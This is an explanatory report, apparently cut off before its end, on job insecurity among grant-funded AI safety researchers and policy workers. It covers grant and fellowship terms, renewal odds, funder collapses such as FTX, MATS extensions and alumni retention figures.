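# Job insecurity among grant-funded workers in AI safety research and policy

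## Who lives on grants in AI safety, and what makes their work precarious

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the people who do it work for governments or for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the rest are grant-funded workers, paid from a philanthropic or public grant that they receive personally or through a small organization. The money often runs out on a known date, sometimes within weeks, and they may not know whether they will get more. This insecurity could plausibly drive people out of the field, steer them away from risky research or push them into the labs. Researchers have measured little of this directly in AI safety, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other research workforces, such as university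 postdocs.

### How the money reaches people

The simplest arrangement is the individual grant, which a funder pays directly to a person, usually for 3 to 12 months of work, with no employment contract. Independent researchers are self-employed people who live on such grants and have no university post. They can apply to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the now closed Long-Term Future Fund. Its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, and EA Funds started it with about $1 million, enough for about seven grants of the largest size or a hundred of the smallest. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by the outgoing fund manager, lists grants to individuals among those that were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund. It says that many such grants took disproportionate time, which gives a busy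 funder a reason to prefer organizations.

A fellowship pays a stipend and provides a mentor for a fixed period of weeks or months. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with senior researchers, runs the best-known one. Some fellows receive an extension, a further funded period for which they often have to be selected again.

Small nonprofits also use grants to pay staff on ordinary employment contracts. A project without its own charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives grants on the project's behalf and sometimes employs its staff. Universities hire postdocs and research engineers on professors' grants. These workers usually get the university's benefits, but the post tends to last only as long as the grant. In policy, think tanks and government offices take people on for fixed terms. For example, GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) is a one-year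 salaried post at a think tank for someone who wants to start a new organization.

Notices from GovAI and MATS (2026) and Larkin's (2026) directory of openings, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, show that the terms offered vary widely.

| Post | Length | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | MATS |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support | Larkin |
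| Astra Fellowship, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Larkin |
| GovAI entrepreneur-in-residence | 1 year | a salary, plus $150,000 in seed funding for the project | GovAI |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits and visa support | Larkin |

The MATS Residency is close to an ordinary job and pays well, but it takes at most 30 people a year. All five posts have an end date.

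### One grant, from donor to worker

In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $50 million for two years to Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes for people entering AI safety. Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and most of what it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff choose what to support, and Kairos decides whom to hire and which programmes to expand.

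Workers at the end of this path differ widely in pay and security. Kairos (2026) advertised senior posts at a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. A programme head there has up to two years of funding behind the salary. Kairos had 12 staff and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. Even if all 18 earned the top salary, they would cost under $5 million of the roughly $25 million available each year, so most of the grant presumably goes to programmes. One programme, the Generator Residency, is run with the Berkeley research centre Constellation for people who want to manage projects and organizations. Residents get a stipend for about three months over the summer, and some can stay for three more. Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time remote research programme that expected to take well over 500 mentees in a single round. SPAR's autumn 2025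 round was unpaid, as the applicant yeedrag noted in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), so a mentee may have no income from the work.

An individual grant pays a worker directly, without an employer in between. On Lightcone Commons, a new platform for dividing up philanthropic money, evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Funders who want to back the same project split its cost. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* puts the first round at $15 million to $25 million, and the money can go straight to a person. This is simpler, but a funder normally doesn't protect workers in the ways an employer can. When a funding decision is late, an employer can pay salaries out of reserves, while an independent researcher has only savings to draw on. An employer can also move someone to another project when the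 first one ends.

### What precarity means

Precarity is insecurity of work and income that the worker cannot control. It has five elements, and a person can fare badly on one but well on the others.

Length of term is the number of months of pay someone has already committed. Chance of renewal is the probability that a new grant or contract will continue the same person's work after the term ends, and learning the answer early helps a good deal. Protections are what the law or a contract provides when something goes wrong: notice, severance, sick pay, health insurance, parental leave, and unemployment benefits. The legal right to stay matters to people working outside their own country, whose permission to live there may end with the job. The last element is the fallback option, the best work or income available without a renewal.

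Grant length and the chance of renewal are separate sources of insecurity, and short grants do most of their harm when renewal is in real doubt. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a researcher lives on six-month grants and has an 80% chance of success at each renewal. Being paid without a break for two years requires three renewals, and the chance of getting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A colleague on a two-year contract, with the same 80% chance of renewal at the end, faces no renewal in that time. If the chance at each renewal were 98% instead, the researcher on short grants would have about a 94% chance of getting through the two years without a gap.

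Precarious work can also be well paid. A resident at MATS on $200,000 a year may have six months of work ahead, while a clerk on a modest public salary may have thirty years. High pay helps because it lets people save, but it does not lengthen the term or make renewal more likely.

Job insecurity also differs from an organization's dependence on one donor. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Its staff could still have years of pay ahead of them, while a charity with ten donors could be a month from closing. But if most of the other nonprofits that might hire a Redwood researcher also rely on Coefficient Giving, a change in its funding plans would threaten both the researcher's current job and the chance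 of finding another.

Risk that people choose freely is harder to separate from precarity. Kairos reports that many more people are making risky moves into AI safety, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. Under the definition, whether their work is precarious depends on whether they can still get out without unbearable hardship, and they can lose that ability after they enter. An engineer who can have the old job back still controls the outcome, but a student who left without a degree may not. The argument that these people knew the terms, preferred the work and have no more claim to security than a start-up founder seems fair as a point about blame, but it has little bearing on whether they can still get out a year later.

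### Three test cases

A machine-learning engineer on a well-paid six-month grant, with a year's savings and a standing offer from a software company, would hardly be precarious. The term is short, renewal is unknown and there are almost no protections, but the fallback is very strong. Savings count as part of the fallback because they give the engineer time to find and take up other work. What is safe for the engineer may still be bad for AI safety. The field loses someone if the engineer returns to ordinary software work when the grant ends, but not if they join a frontier lab's safety team, because retention means staying in AI safety work of any kind.

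A policy fellow from abroad might have a one-year term at a Washington think tank, with a decent stipend and health insurance. The fellow does better than the engineer on the first three elements. But if the fellow's visa depends on the fellowship, then when the year ends the fellow will need an employer who is both willing to hire and able to sponsor a visa. This rules out many jobs that would be a good fallback for an American, and makes the fellow the most precarious of the three. Adding up scores for the five elements would not show this, because one weak element can make another much worse.

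The third case is a permanent employee of a nonprofit that has four months of money left. The contract has no end date, but the committed pay runs out two months sooner than the engineer's. The employee has some protections, such as notice and probably unemployment benefit, although a promise of severance means little if the employer has run out of money. Renewal depends on a funder's decision about the whole organization, and the employee may never see the application or know how much money is left. If the grant comes through, most of the risk disappears, even though the contract stays the same. A survey that recorded only whether jobs were permanent would misclassify this employee as secure.

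### How many people this concerns

Nobody knows how many people in AI safety are precarious in this sense. People who try to estimate the number tend to use two figures, neither of which was produced for that purpose.

A count posted in September 2025 estimated that AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one. The author used Google and an AI research tool to find the organizations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff at each, arriving at 620 at active technical organizations and 489 at those working on policy, governance and advocacy. The list is rough, and one nonprofit, Apart Research, appears on it twice. A reader from a Berkeley centre replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and a reader from a Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 belonged on the list. About 110 of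 the posts are at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and another 135 or so are in government bodies, so more than a fifth of the total is not the kind of grant-funded work discussed here. Independent researchers barely appear because the author counted by organization, and only two researchers have one-person entries under their own names. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a looser and larger figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI.

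The second number, 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026, comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Topaz, 2026), an April 2026 post announcing the Generator Residency. According to a footnote, the figure draws on a separate analysis of 20 programmes, which used public and private information and extrapolated from data that stopped in late 2024. Around 300 more places are in programmes for journalists, founders, policy staff and other non-researchers. The 20 research programmes include SPAR, and one SPAR round of 500 would make up a fifth to a quarter of the projection. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* objected to grouping SPAR with full-time paid fellowships. For anyone interested in income, the objection is right, because an unpaid evening project does not make someone a grant-funded worker.

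The 1,100 figure counts jobs that exist at one moment, whereas the 2,000 to 2,500 figure counts fellowship places that open and close over a year, and one person can fill two of them. So even if both figures were exact, they would not show that temporary workers outnumber permanent ones by two to one. Multiplying the yearly places by the average stay in years gives the number of people at work at any one time. If every place were full-time and lasted three months, that would be 500 to 625 people. If half the places were instead part-time, at a quarter of a working week, the full-time equivalent would be about 310 to 390. These durations are assumptions, and extensions and individual grants would add to the total. But on any reasonable estimate, fellows are a substantial minority beside the 1,100. The 1,100 jobs may not all be permanent either, since the count did not record contract types.

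*Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI* is a form from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It is used as a hiring directory. People who fill it in share their details with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders, and only a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn page are required. 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a tabulation of the responses. Even a full tabulation would give a skewed picture of who has secure work, because people who want a new job have the most reason to fill in the form.

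Other sources are also incomplete. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, but a grant to an organization does not show how many people it pays or for how long. Studies of former fellows, such as *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, rely on those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all fellows. No published census separates permanent from temporary work in AI safety, or records how many months of pay people have left or whose visa depends on the job.

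## Short grants and uncertain renewal

Someone living on an individual grant has to apply for the next one after only a few months of work, usually with little finished to show, and then wait for a decision. If the application is rejected, or the new money arrives after the current grant runs out, there is a gap in their pay.

### From the first application to the second

Grant-funded researchers often have their first unpaid stretch before they apply for any grant. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 account by a self-employed researcher, describes leaving a data science job in late 2018 and getting a first grant in late 2019. The researcher thought someone with a clear aim from the start could get one in a few months. Newcomers spend this time reading, settling on a research plan and publishing enough of it for a stranger to judge. A reference from someone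 the funder trusts can substitute for published work, but a newcomer is less likely to have one.

Applying is quick. This researcher spent about a day on each application, and the form described in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* has only four required sections. But three programmes with published figures rejected most applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known source of small AI safety grants, accepted 19.3% of applications in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, a machine-compiled, second-hand source. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives grants to projects of every kind, funded 42 of 654 applications, about 6%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025*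 (2025).

These rates presumably understate a returning grantee's chance of renewal, because the grantee has work to show and a record with the funder. No AI safety funder appears to have published a renewal rate, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Applicants then wait for a decision. The shortest wait promised recently was at grantmaking.ai, an online platform that offered $1 million in July 2026. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for policy proposals that closed in October 2026, allowed several weeks more. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) set the longest timetable, for the first round of the platform of the same name.

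| Funder | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | $5,000 to $50,000 | about 2 weeks | promised |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | $25,000 (overall median) | 29 days (median) | measured |
| Astralis Foundation, autumn 2026 | $100,000 to $2 million | up to 8 weeks | promised |
| Lightcone Commons, terms at launch | no fixed range | 2 to 5 months | promised |

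Waits at Lightcone Commons vary because rounds take place every three months, and the first deadline fell two months before the decisions. Someone who applied on August 23, 2026 could expect an answer around October 23, while someone who applied a day later would wait until about January 23. Payment could take another month. When a reader complained about this, Habryka replied that only the first round would shut out late applications, and that later waits should average about two months. Rounds might become monthly in 2027, with answers in two to three weeks. The operators of Lightcone Commons, who are promoting their service as faster, say the average wait for charitable grants is more than six months.

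Some applicants can also wait much longer than the median. Monthly applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, while the money available shrank. By early July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about as much as it had recently been spending each month. Its managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met their standard. One applicant wrote publicly that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. A manager apologized for the delay and the missed emails, and said an explanation should have just arrived. Another reader knew an applicant who had never heard of the hold and now suspected their application was part of it.

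These two complaints do not show how many people waited that long, but they do show why silence can be worse than rejection. A rejected applicant can take another job, while someone whose good application is on hold has a reason to keep waiting and no date to plan around.

A fund may approve a grant well before paying it. When the fund published its grants for 2022 and early 2023, it had approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who works on AI alignment, but had not yet paid it. The individual stipends that the fund described typically lasted between four months and a year. One exception was a two-year stipend for the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, half of which came from the fund and half from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. A later list of borderline grants, which the managers fictionalized to protect applicants, had stipends of four, six, eight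 and ten months and one of three years for a PhD. Another stipend on that list, described as "9 months", covered three people for three months each.

The median grant of $25,000 would cover a little over three months' pay for the researcher in the 2021 account, who expected to make about $90,000 that year. But the fund also paid for travel, meetups and part-time projects, which probably lower the median.

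With grants this short, the wait for renewal takes up a large part of the term. If a decision and payment take three months, a researcher on a six-month grant has to reapply halfway through to avoid a gap in funding, with at most three months of results. A researcher on a twelve-month grant would have up to nine. Under the launch terms of Lightcone Commons, a decision could take five months and payment another month, so in the worst case a researcher on a six-month grant would have to reapply on the first day.

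If the new money comes late, the researcher can live on savings, take other work or continue unpaid. The organizers of AI Safety Camp, a training programme, ran an edition for 150 participants without pay. When they raised money for the next one, they argued that back pay was reasonable because it would maintain their personal savings.

### What short terms do to the odds

This example again uses an invented 80% chance of success at each renewal. A worker on six-month grants needs five renewals to stay funded for three unbroken years, and the chance of getting all five is about 33%. A worker on twelve-month grants needs two renewals, and the chance of getting both is 64%. In this example, halving the length of the grant roughly halves the chance of staying funded for three years.

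The comparison assumes that each decision carries the same risk, however recent the last one was. But the risk may build up month by month, because a funder can run short of money, or a research topic can fall out of favour, at any time. If the chance of getting through a year is 80%, the chance of getting through six months is the square root of 0.8, or about 89%. Three yearly renewals at 80% and six half-yearly ones at 89% both give about a 51% chance of starting a fourth year. The researcher on yearly grants is still slightly more likely to be paid right through the third year (64% against 57%), because their last decision before the end of that year comes at month 24 and the other researcher's comes at month 30.

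Shorter grants give researchers less notice before their money runs out, even if the risk of losing a funder is constant. If a funder loses interest at a random point in the term, a researcher on six-month grants has an average of three months of funding left, and one on twelve-month grants has six. The researcher has that long to find another funder or a job, provided they hear the news at once.

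Real funders create risk both through individual decisions and through changes over time. *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists conflicts of interest and a lack of time for in-depth evaluation among the reasons for turning down good ideas. A longer grant reduces this kind of risk because it means fewer decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when less money was available for such work, and its managers estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. A longer grant would have delayed that problem for the people affected, and funding might have recovered before some of them had to reapply.

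### Does one grant lead to another?

People disagree about how secure grant-funded work is. In a 2022 online discussion, someone considering a career on grants called it "a scary situation with essentially zero job security". An independent researcher in the United States replied that getting a grant one year is strong evidence that the same person can get one the next, because they will have another year of relevant experience and better contacts. This researcher had kept an old job until the first one-year grant was final, and had so far received every renewal well before the money ran out. The researcher acknowledged that this was a sample of one, and thought a general fall in funding was possible but unlikely in the near future. FTX, whose founders were then among the largest donors to AI safety, collapsed that November.

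A commenter replied that this was too optimistic about first grants, because funders often use them to test whether a person suits the work. Such a grant can be worth making even if there is only a 20% chance that the person turns out to be excellent. The commenter did not know how often grantees won renewals, but advised people on grants of three months or a year not to consider them about as secure as ordinary jobs unless the funder had explicitly said so.

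Both could be right, because grantees differ in their chances of renewal. If half of them were certain of renewal every time and the other half had a 60% chance, the average chance at the first renewal would be 80%. Only people in the weaker half would drop out, so the average for those remaining would rise to 85% at the second renewal and 89% at the third. These percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever funders can tell strong work from weak. The first renewal is the riskiest, and people who have lasted several years will tend to remember renewal as easier than a newcomer will find it.

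Turner's record with the Long-Term Future Fund shows how well the cycle can go. The fund listed $30,000 for him in 2020, another $30,000 in 2021 and a $31,500 supplement to a fellowship in 2022. It listed $115,411 in 2023 for a team he led, and then the $220,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated that last grant, strongly disagreed with the direction of much of Turner's research but thought the work itself was good. He supported Turner partly because the work had proved some of his own expectations wrong. That is a generous way to judge a renewal, but it relied on one person having followed Turner's work closely for years.

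The most pessimistic view in the dispute comes from a 2021 comment by a researcher with funding for a year or two. The commenter thought that a first grant was quite easy to get, but that the field had no long-term plan for funding people outside the labs. When the money ended, the commenter could look for a job at a big lab or try to win a grant every year for a decade, which would be stressful and might not be possible. The commenter also thought that project-based funding was a bad fit for work that takes at least a year of study to learn. A person could spend two years on the study and the project, lose most of their chances in their previous career, and then find that no one wanted to pay for a second project.

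The comment compared researchers who help to build the field to the driver in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises to pay the driver on reaching town, but will have no reason to pay once there. Funders have much more money now than in 2021, and the MATS Residency gives a few people longer terms. But an independent researcher whose second or third grant is ending still has little certainty about what comes next.

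### When the funder disappears

A researcher can do good work and reapply on time but still lose funding because the funder no longer exists. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the largest supporters of AI safety for most of 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees who had been paid feared that they would have to return the money to the exchange's creditors.

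The damage also reached people whom FTX had never funded, because grantees who had lost FTX money turned to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard within weeks, and the hold on applications came the following summer. In 2023 Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay much lower stipends, even if it lost some talented people, to cope better with such shocks.

The Long-Term Future Fund's own closure, in August 2026, was far more orderly. Since 2017 it had made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, and it still had about $3.7 million left. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who ran it, explained that other funders had since built large programmes for the same kinds of work, and that he and the other managers had found work that seemed more valuable. About a quarter of the remaining money went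 to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on August 11. The managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so, for people who had already applied and for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

If applicants had ticked a box months earlier allowing the fund to share their applications, the managers sent the pending ones to Lightcone Commons, and the applicants did not have to apply again. The managers might also pass promising applications to the new fund. Applicants who had left the box blank could still receive some of the remaining money, but they had to apply again to be considered anywhere else. Parikh promised every applicant an answer.

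The closure could mean a longer wait even for people whose applications were transferred. A hypothetical researcher who applied in mid-June would have expected a decision in about a month. Unless the old fund approved the application first, the next decision was due in late October, with payment up to a month later. The researcher could therefore wait about five months for the money, nearly the length of a six-month grant.

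Existing grantees' standing with the old fund is harder to transfer. Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which is why the new team did not take over the name. By the same reasoning, a grantee's standing was largely with the fund's managers. Some of it survives, since Parikh advises the new fund and both he and Habryka are evaluators at Lightcone Commons. But a researcher like Turner, whose case rested on years of close attention from one manager, may have to start again with people who know the work much less well.

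The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time and has a full-time team, whereas the old managers mostly made grants alongside other jobs. Its managers recognize that slow decisions push applicants towards a PhD or a more secure job, but they have not yet promised a response time and warned that the first few months would be slower. They plan to publish figures in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026.

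Renewal could be a bigger problem than speed. EA Funds says the fund provides early-stage money to individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects. A researcher seeking a third year of support for the same work does not obviously fit that description. The fund may well make such grants, but its stated purpose gives grantees little reason to count on them.

Lightcone Commons has no such preference for new work, but its decision-makers can change between rounds, because funders can join or leave before each one and choose afresh which evaluators to follow. A grantee whose main supporter drops out therefore has to win over someone else. Once funders have settled their allocations, they promise to pay within two months, although Habryka tells applicants to expect the money within one. A funder who breaks the promise is permanently banned from taking part, and the platform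 will try to find a replacement. The ban should deter careless donors from missing payments, but it would not prevent a donor from defaulting because of bankruptcy.

To shorten the wait, the platform lets funders give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately on their own judgement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back to the grantor's budget. Habryka wants most successful applicants in future rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. These grants are faster because fewer people check each one. FTX also let chosen individuals give away its money, and Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suggested in November that the field might be returning to that freewheeling style.

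According to Lightcone Commons, the funders had decided the first round of grants by mid-November 2026. The platform offers individuals fiscal sponsorship if their work counts as charitable. Researchers in Russia and India will probably get nothing, because Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants there. An applicant in India suggested paying for research under a service contract instead, arguing that this would fall outside India's rules on foreign donations. Habryka agreed to look into it, but in November Lightcone Commons' advice to applicants still named both countries as difficult to fund.

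A fund can also become less useful to its grantees after a change of management. The AI Safety Fund, which frontier labs and several philanthropists financed, lost its administrator when the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems. Grantees with broader projects could no longer expect a renewal, even though the fund still had money.

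The Long-Term Future Fund closed while other funders were expanding, so its applicants could apply elsewhere. FTX's grantees had to look for new funding just as other funders were running short of money, and a fall in AI companies' share prices could put grantees in that position again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on the draft reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn both have much of their wealth in AI. When Lightcone Commons launched, the two accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million that funders had tentatively offered for its first round.

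## Successive temporary posts and weak fallback options

When a fellowship ends, the next paid work available is often another temporary post. One reason is that research takes longer than most fellowships last. MATS found that fellows who stayed on in spring 2024 had only started to build momentum during its ten-week programme and were far from having results to publish. They needed funding for more months to produce the work that might win them a job.

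### How often one fellowship follows another

The best count of repeat fellowships comes from a study by Christopher Clay, who went by hand through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships that might lead straight into a job. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
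|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |

Fellows at ERA, a research fellowship, were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, and Clay suspects that ERA feeds other programmes. Other fellowships tended to come before MATS rather than after it, which fits its reputation as one of the hardest programmes to get into. Talos, which focuses on placing people in jobs, had high rates of other fellowships both before and after.

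A second fellowship, then, is a step up for some people. Clay wrote that the 11% did not seem very efficient, but several readers disagreed. One had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared them to students who do several internships before graduating. Another thought that some people need six months to change careers where others need three. Both explanations are reasonable, but they assume that people return for the training. Another reader wondered how many return mainly for the income and would be better served by a grant, but nobody seems to have asked them.

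LinkedIn profiles are a skewed sample, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to list a fellowship. People also tend to leave out less competitive programmes, which hides some repeats, and those still in a fellowship had not yet had time for another. Clay also counted only fellowships, which is a bigger limitation. Someone who went from MATS to a six-month grant and then a second grant would count as having done one fellowship, so the share who move from one temporary post to another is probably well above 11%.

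### After the extension

MATS fellows who wanted to stay on in 2024 had to go through another round of selection. Fifty applied for an extension of about four months, and MATS accepted 36. Each needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that satisfied reviewers, and outside funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. The extension was in effect an individual grant with some supervision and usually an office.

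Towards the end of the program, 16 fellows told MATS about their plans. Almost all hoped to join an existing safety organization. Between 30% and 50% were worried about funding and stability, and at least one wondered whether repeating MATS was the best realistic option.

About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36. Six were doing independent research and four were in PhD programmes. About three had jobs at established organizations, although MATS's summary lists only one person at a technical safety organization. One had co-founded an organization, one was building skills in industry outside AI safety, and three were unemployed.

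MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions, and also mentioned weak backup plans, skill gaps and the difficulty of leaving a supervised programme. Half the cohort did not reply, and one different answer would have moved the unemployment rate from 17% to 11% or 22%, so the rate is a poor guide to the general risk. Still, few respondents had found the kind of job that nearly everyone wanted.

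MATS has since improved its extension terms. It still required outside funding for extensions in its call for the next winter programme, but it dropped that condition for summer 2025 and lengthened the extension to 6–12 months (MATS, 2025). According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the organization now arranges the funding itself and accepts about 80% of fellows who apply. The stipend is $7,680 a month. Fellows now have one fewer funder to convince and more time before their next search, so they may do better than the 2024 group.

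### Why employers want people who need little supervision

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main obstacle they described was a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of guidance drops, so even a well-funded organization may be unable to take on many beginners. It looks instead for people who can choose a problem and work on it alone from the start.

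To judge whether a candidate can work independently, employers trust the word of a respected researcher who has worked with them more than interviews or even publications. Fellowships often provide such references, but a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Employers may therefore want more evidence even when a fellow finishes with good results and a warm reference. Another fellowship, an extension or a grant gives them that evidence at someone else's expense. Some organizations also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. These trials might help people whom employers now overlook, but would also add another short post.

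In a discussion a few months after FTX's collapse, a researcher with a full-time AI safety job doubted that independent research is an effective way for most beginners to prove they can work without supervision, because people rarely become senior researchers without learning from someone experienced. If so, the shortage of supervisors sustains itself, because beginners whom organizations cannot supervise work alone and rarely become senior enough to supervise others. Another participant, however, expected the best juniors to be ready to lead teams after a year or two of independent research.

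Research managers could relieve some of the pressure by helping researchers plan and finish projects, and they don't need to be leading scientists themselves. But 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that they are hard to find too, because the work requires management experience and some knowledge of the research.

That report draws on a conversation with MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, so it is not independent of Teichman's. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route to hiring. Teichman describes the interviews as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer from governance than from technical work. Teichman also found that some large organizations could have absorbed more staff but were limited by internal headcount caps. Even so, a shortage of supervisors would explain how capable people can be left without lasting jobs while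 the field's budgets grow.

### The comparison with postdocs

Universities have long relied on a similar sequence of posts. Postdocs, who are researchers with a PhD, work on fixed-term contracts, often several in a row, while they compete for a much smaller number of permanent positions. In a 2026 online discussion of mental health, Zsolt Kelly Bene argued that early careers in AI safety look very similar. Bene was replying to a commenter who thought the comparison unhelpful, saying that academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded.

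Kelly Bene first considers how much of the work is temporary, comparing the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship places expected in 2026 with the roughly 1,100 jobs. Bene accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable, but temporary work is common enough for the premise to hold in a weaker form.

Kelly Bene then argues that people face selection repeatedly, citing Clay's figures and an earlier statement by Ryan Kidd. According to Kidd, 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for independent research funding straight after the programme, which made them "effectively self-employed". Kidd's figure is better evidence than Clay's 11% because it covers grants, but it dates from when MATS did not pay for extensions.

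Kelly Bene argues that lasting jobs are scarce, citing the 18 extension fellows and Teichman's interviews. The interviews are stronger evidence because they cover many employers and offer an explanation. Kelly Bene also interprets the claim that about 80% of MATS alumni stay in AI safety as meaning that they move between temporary posts more than they settle into lasting jobs. This is the weakest premise, because nobody has published what contracts those alumni hold.

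Kelly Bene acknowledges that some fellowships pay well, but points out that postdocs are usually funded for years and fellows for months. AI safety fellowships may therefore be less secure than postdocs in terms of length. The gap has narrowed at MATS, where a fellow who receives the longest extension now has about 15 months in total.

The argument that AI safety is better funded holds up well for pay, but it is less convincing for permanent jobs if organizations are short of supervisors rather than money. Increasing funding only for fellowships could even worsen the competition by adding junior staff faster than the field produces people to manage them.

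The field's growth is a better reason to doubt the comparison with academia. Universities add permanent posts slowly, while a young, growing field needs new supervisors and can promote the people it has just trained. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) cites Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which tripled its staff in a year. If organizations stopped growing while fellowships kept admitting people at the present rate, AI safety would look much more like academia. Kelly Bene calls the comparison tentative and wants someone to survey newcomers about how their funding leads to jobs.

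### What an 80% retention figure measures

The 80% figure has more than one source. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Clay got a similar figure for the nine fellowships, but worked quickly, relying on AI tools and personal judgement, and did not formally define work in AI safety. Zurek thinks the true share for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

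An earlier survey shows that a figure like this can include interns and independent researchers. MATS (2024) heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% described their work as AI safety research. That total combined 49% who were working or interning on the subject with 29% who were doing independent research, so more than a third of those who had stayed in the field were independent researchers. One respondent had been applying for suitable safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful.

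The 72 respondents were also only 46% of the alumni. If none of the others had stayed in the field, the share of all alumni who stayed would be about 36%, and if all of them had, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually more willing to respond. MATS (2026) warns of this bias in its analysis of a later alumni survey, with 123 respondents, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

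Even a perfect count would measure retention rather than job security. Of the 18 extension fellows who replied in 2024, 15 (83%) were doing at least some AI safety work, but only about three had jobs at established organizations. An 80% figure is therefore compatible with the circulation that Kelly Bene describes, but also with most alumni having permanent jobs. To find out which is true, MATS would have to ask alumni what kind of contract they have, when it ends and how long they have gone without pay since the fellowship.

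### What people can fall back on

When a post ends, a person might return to industry, start a PhD, find another funder or live on savings for a while.

The field depends so heavily on Coefficient Giving that other funders are a limited fallback. Coefficient Giving avoids some categories of projects, according to Zurek, and people who do that kind of work have far fewer places to apply.

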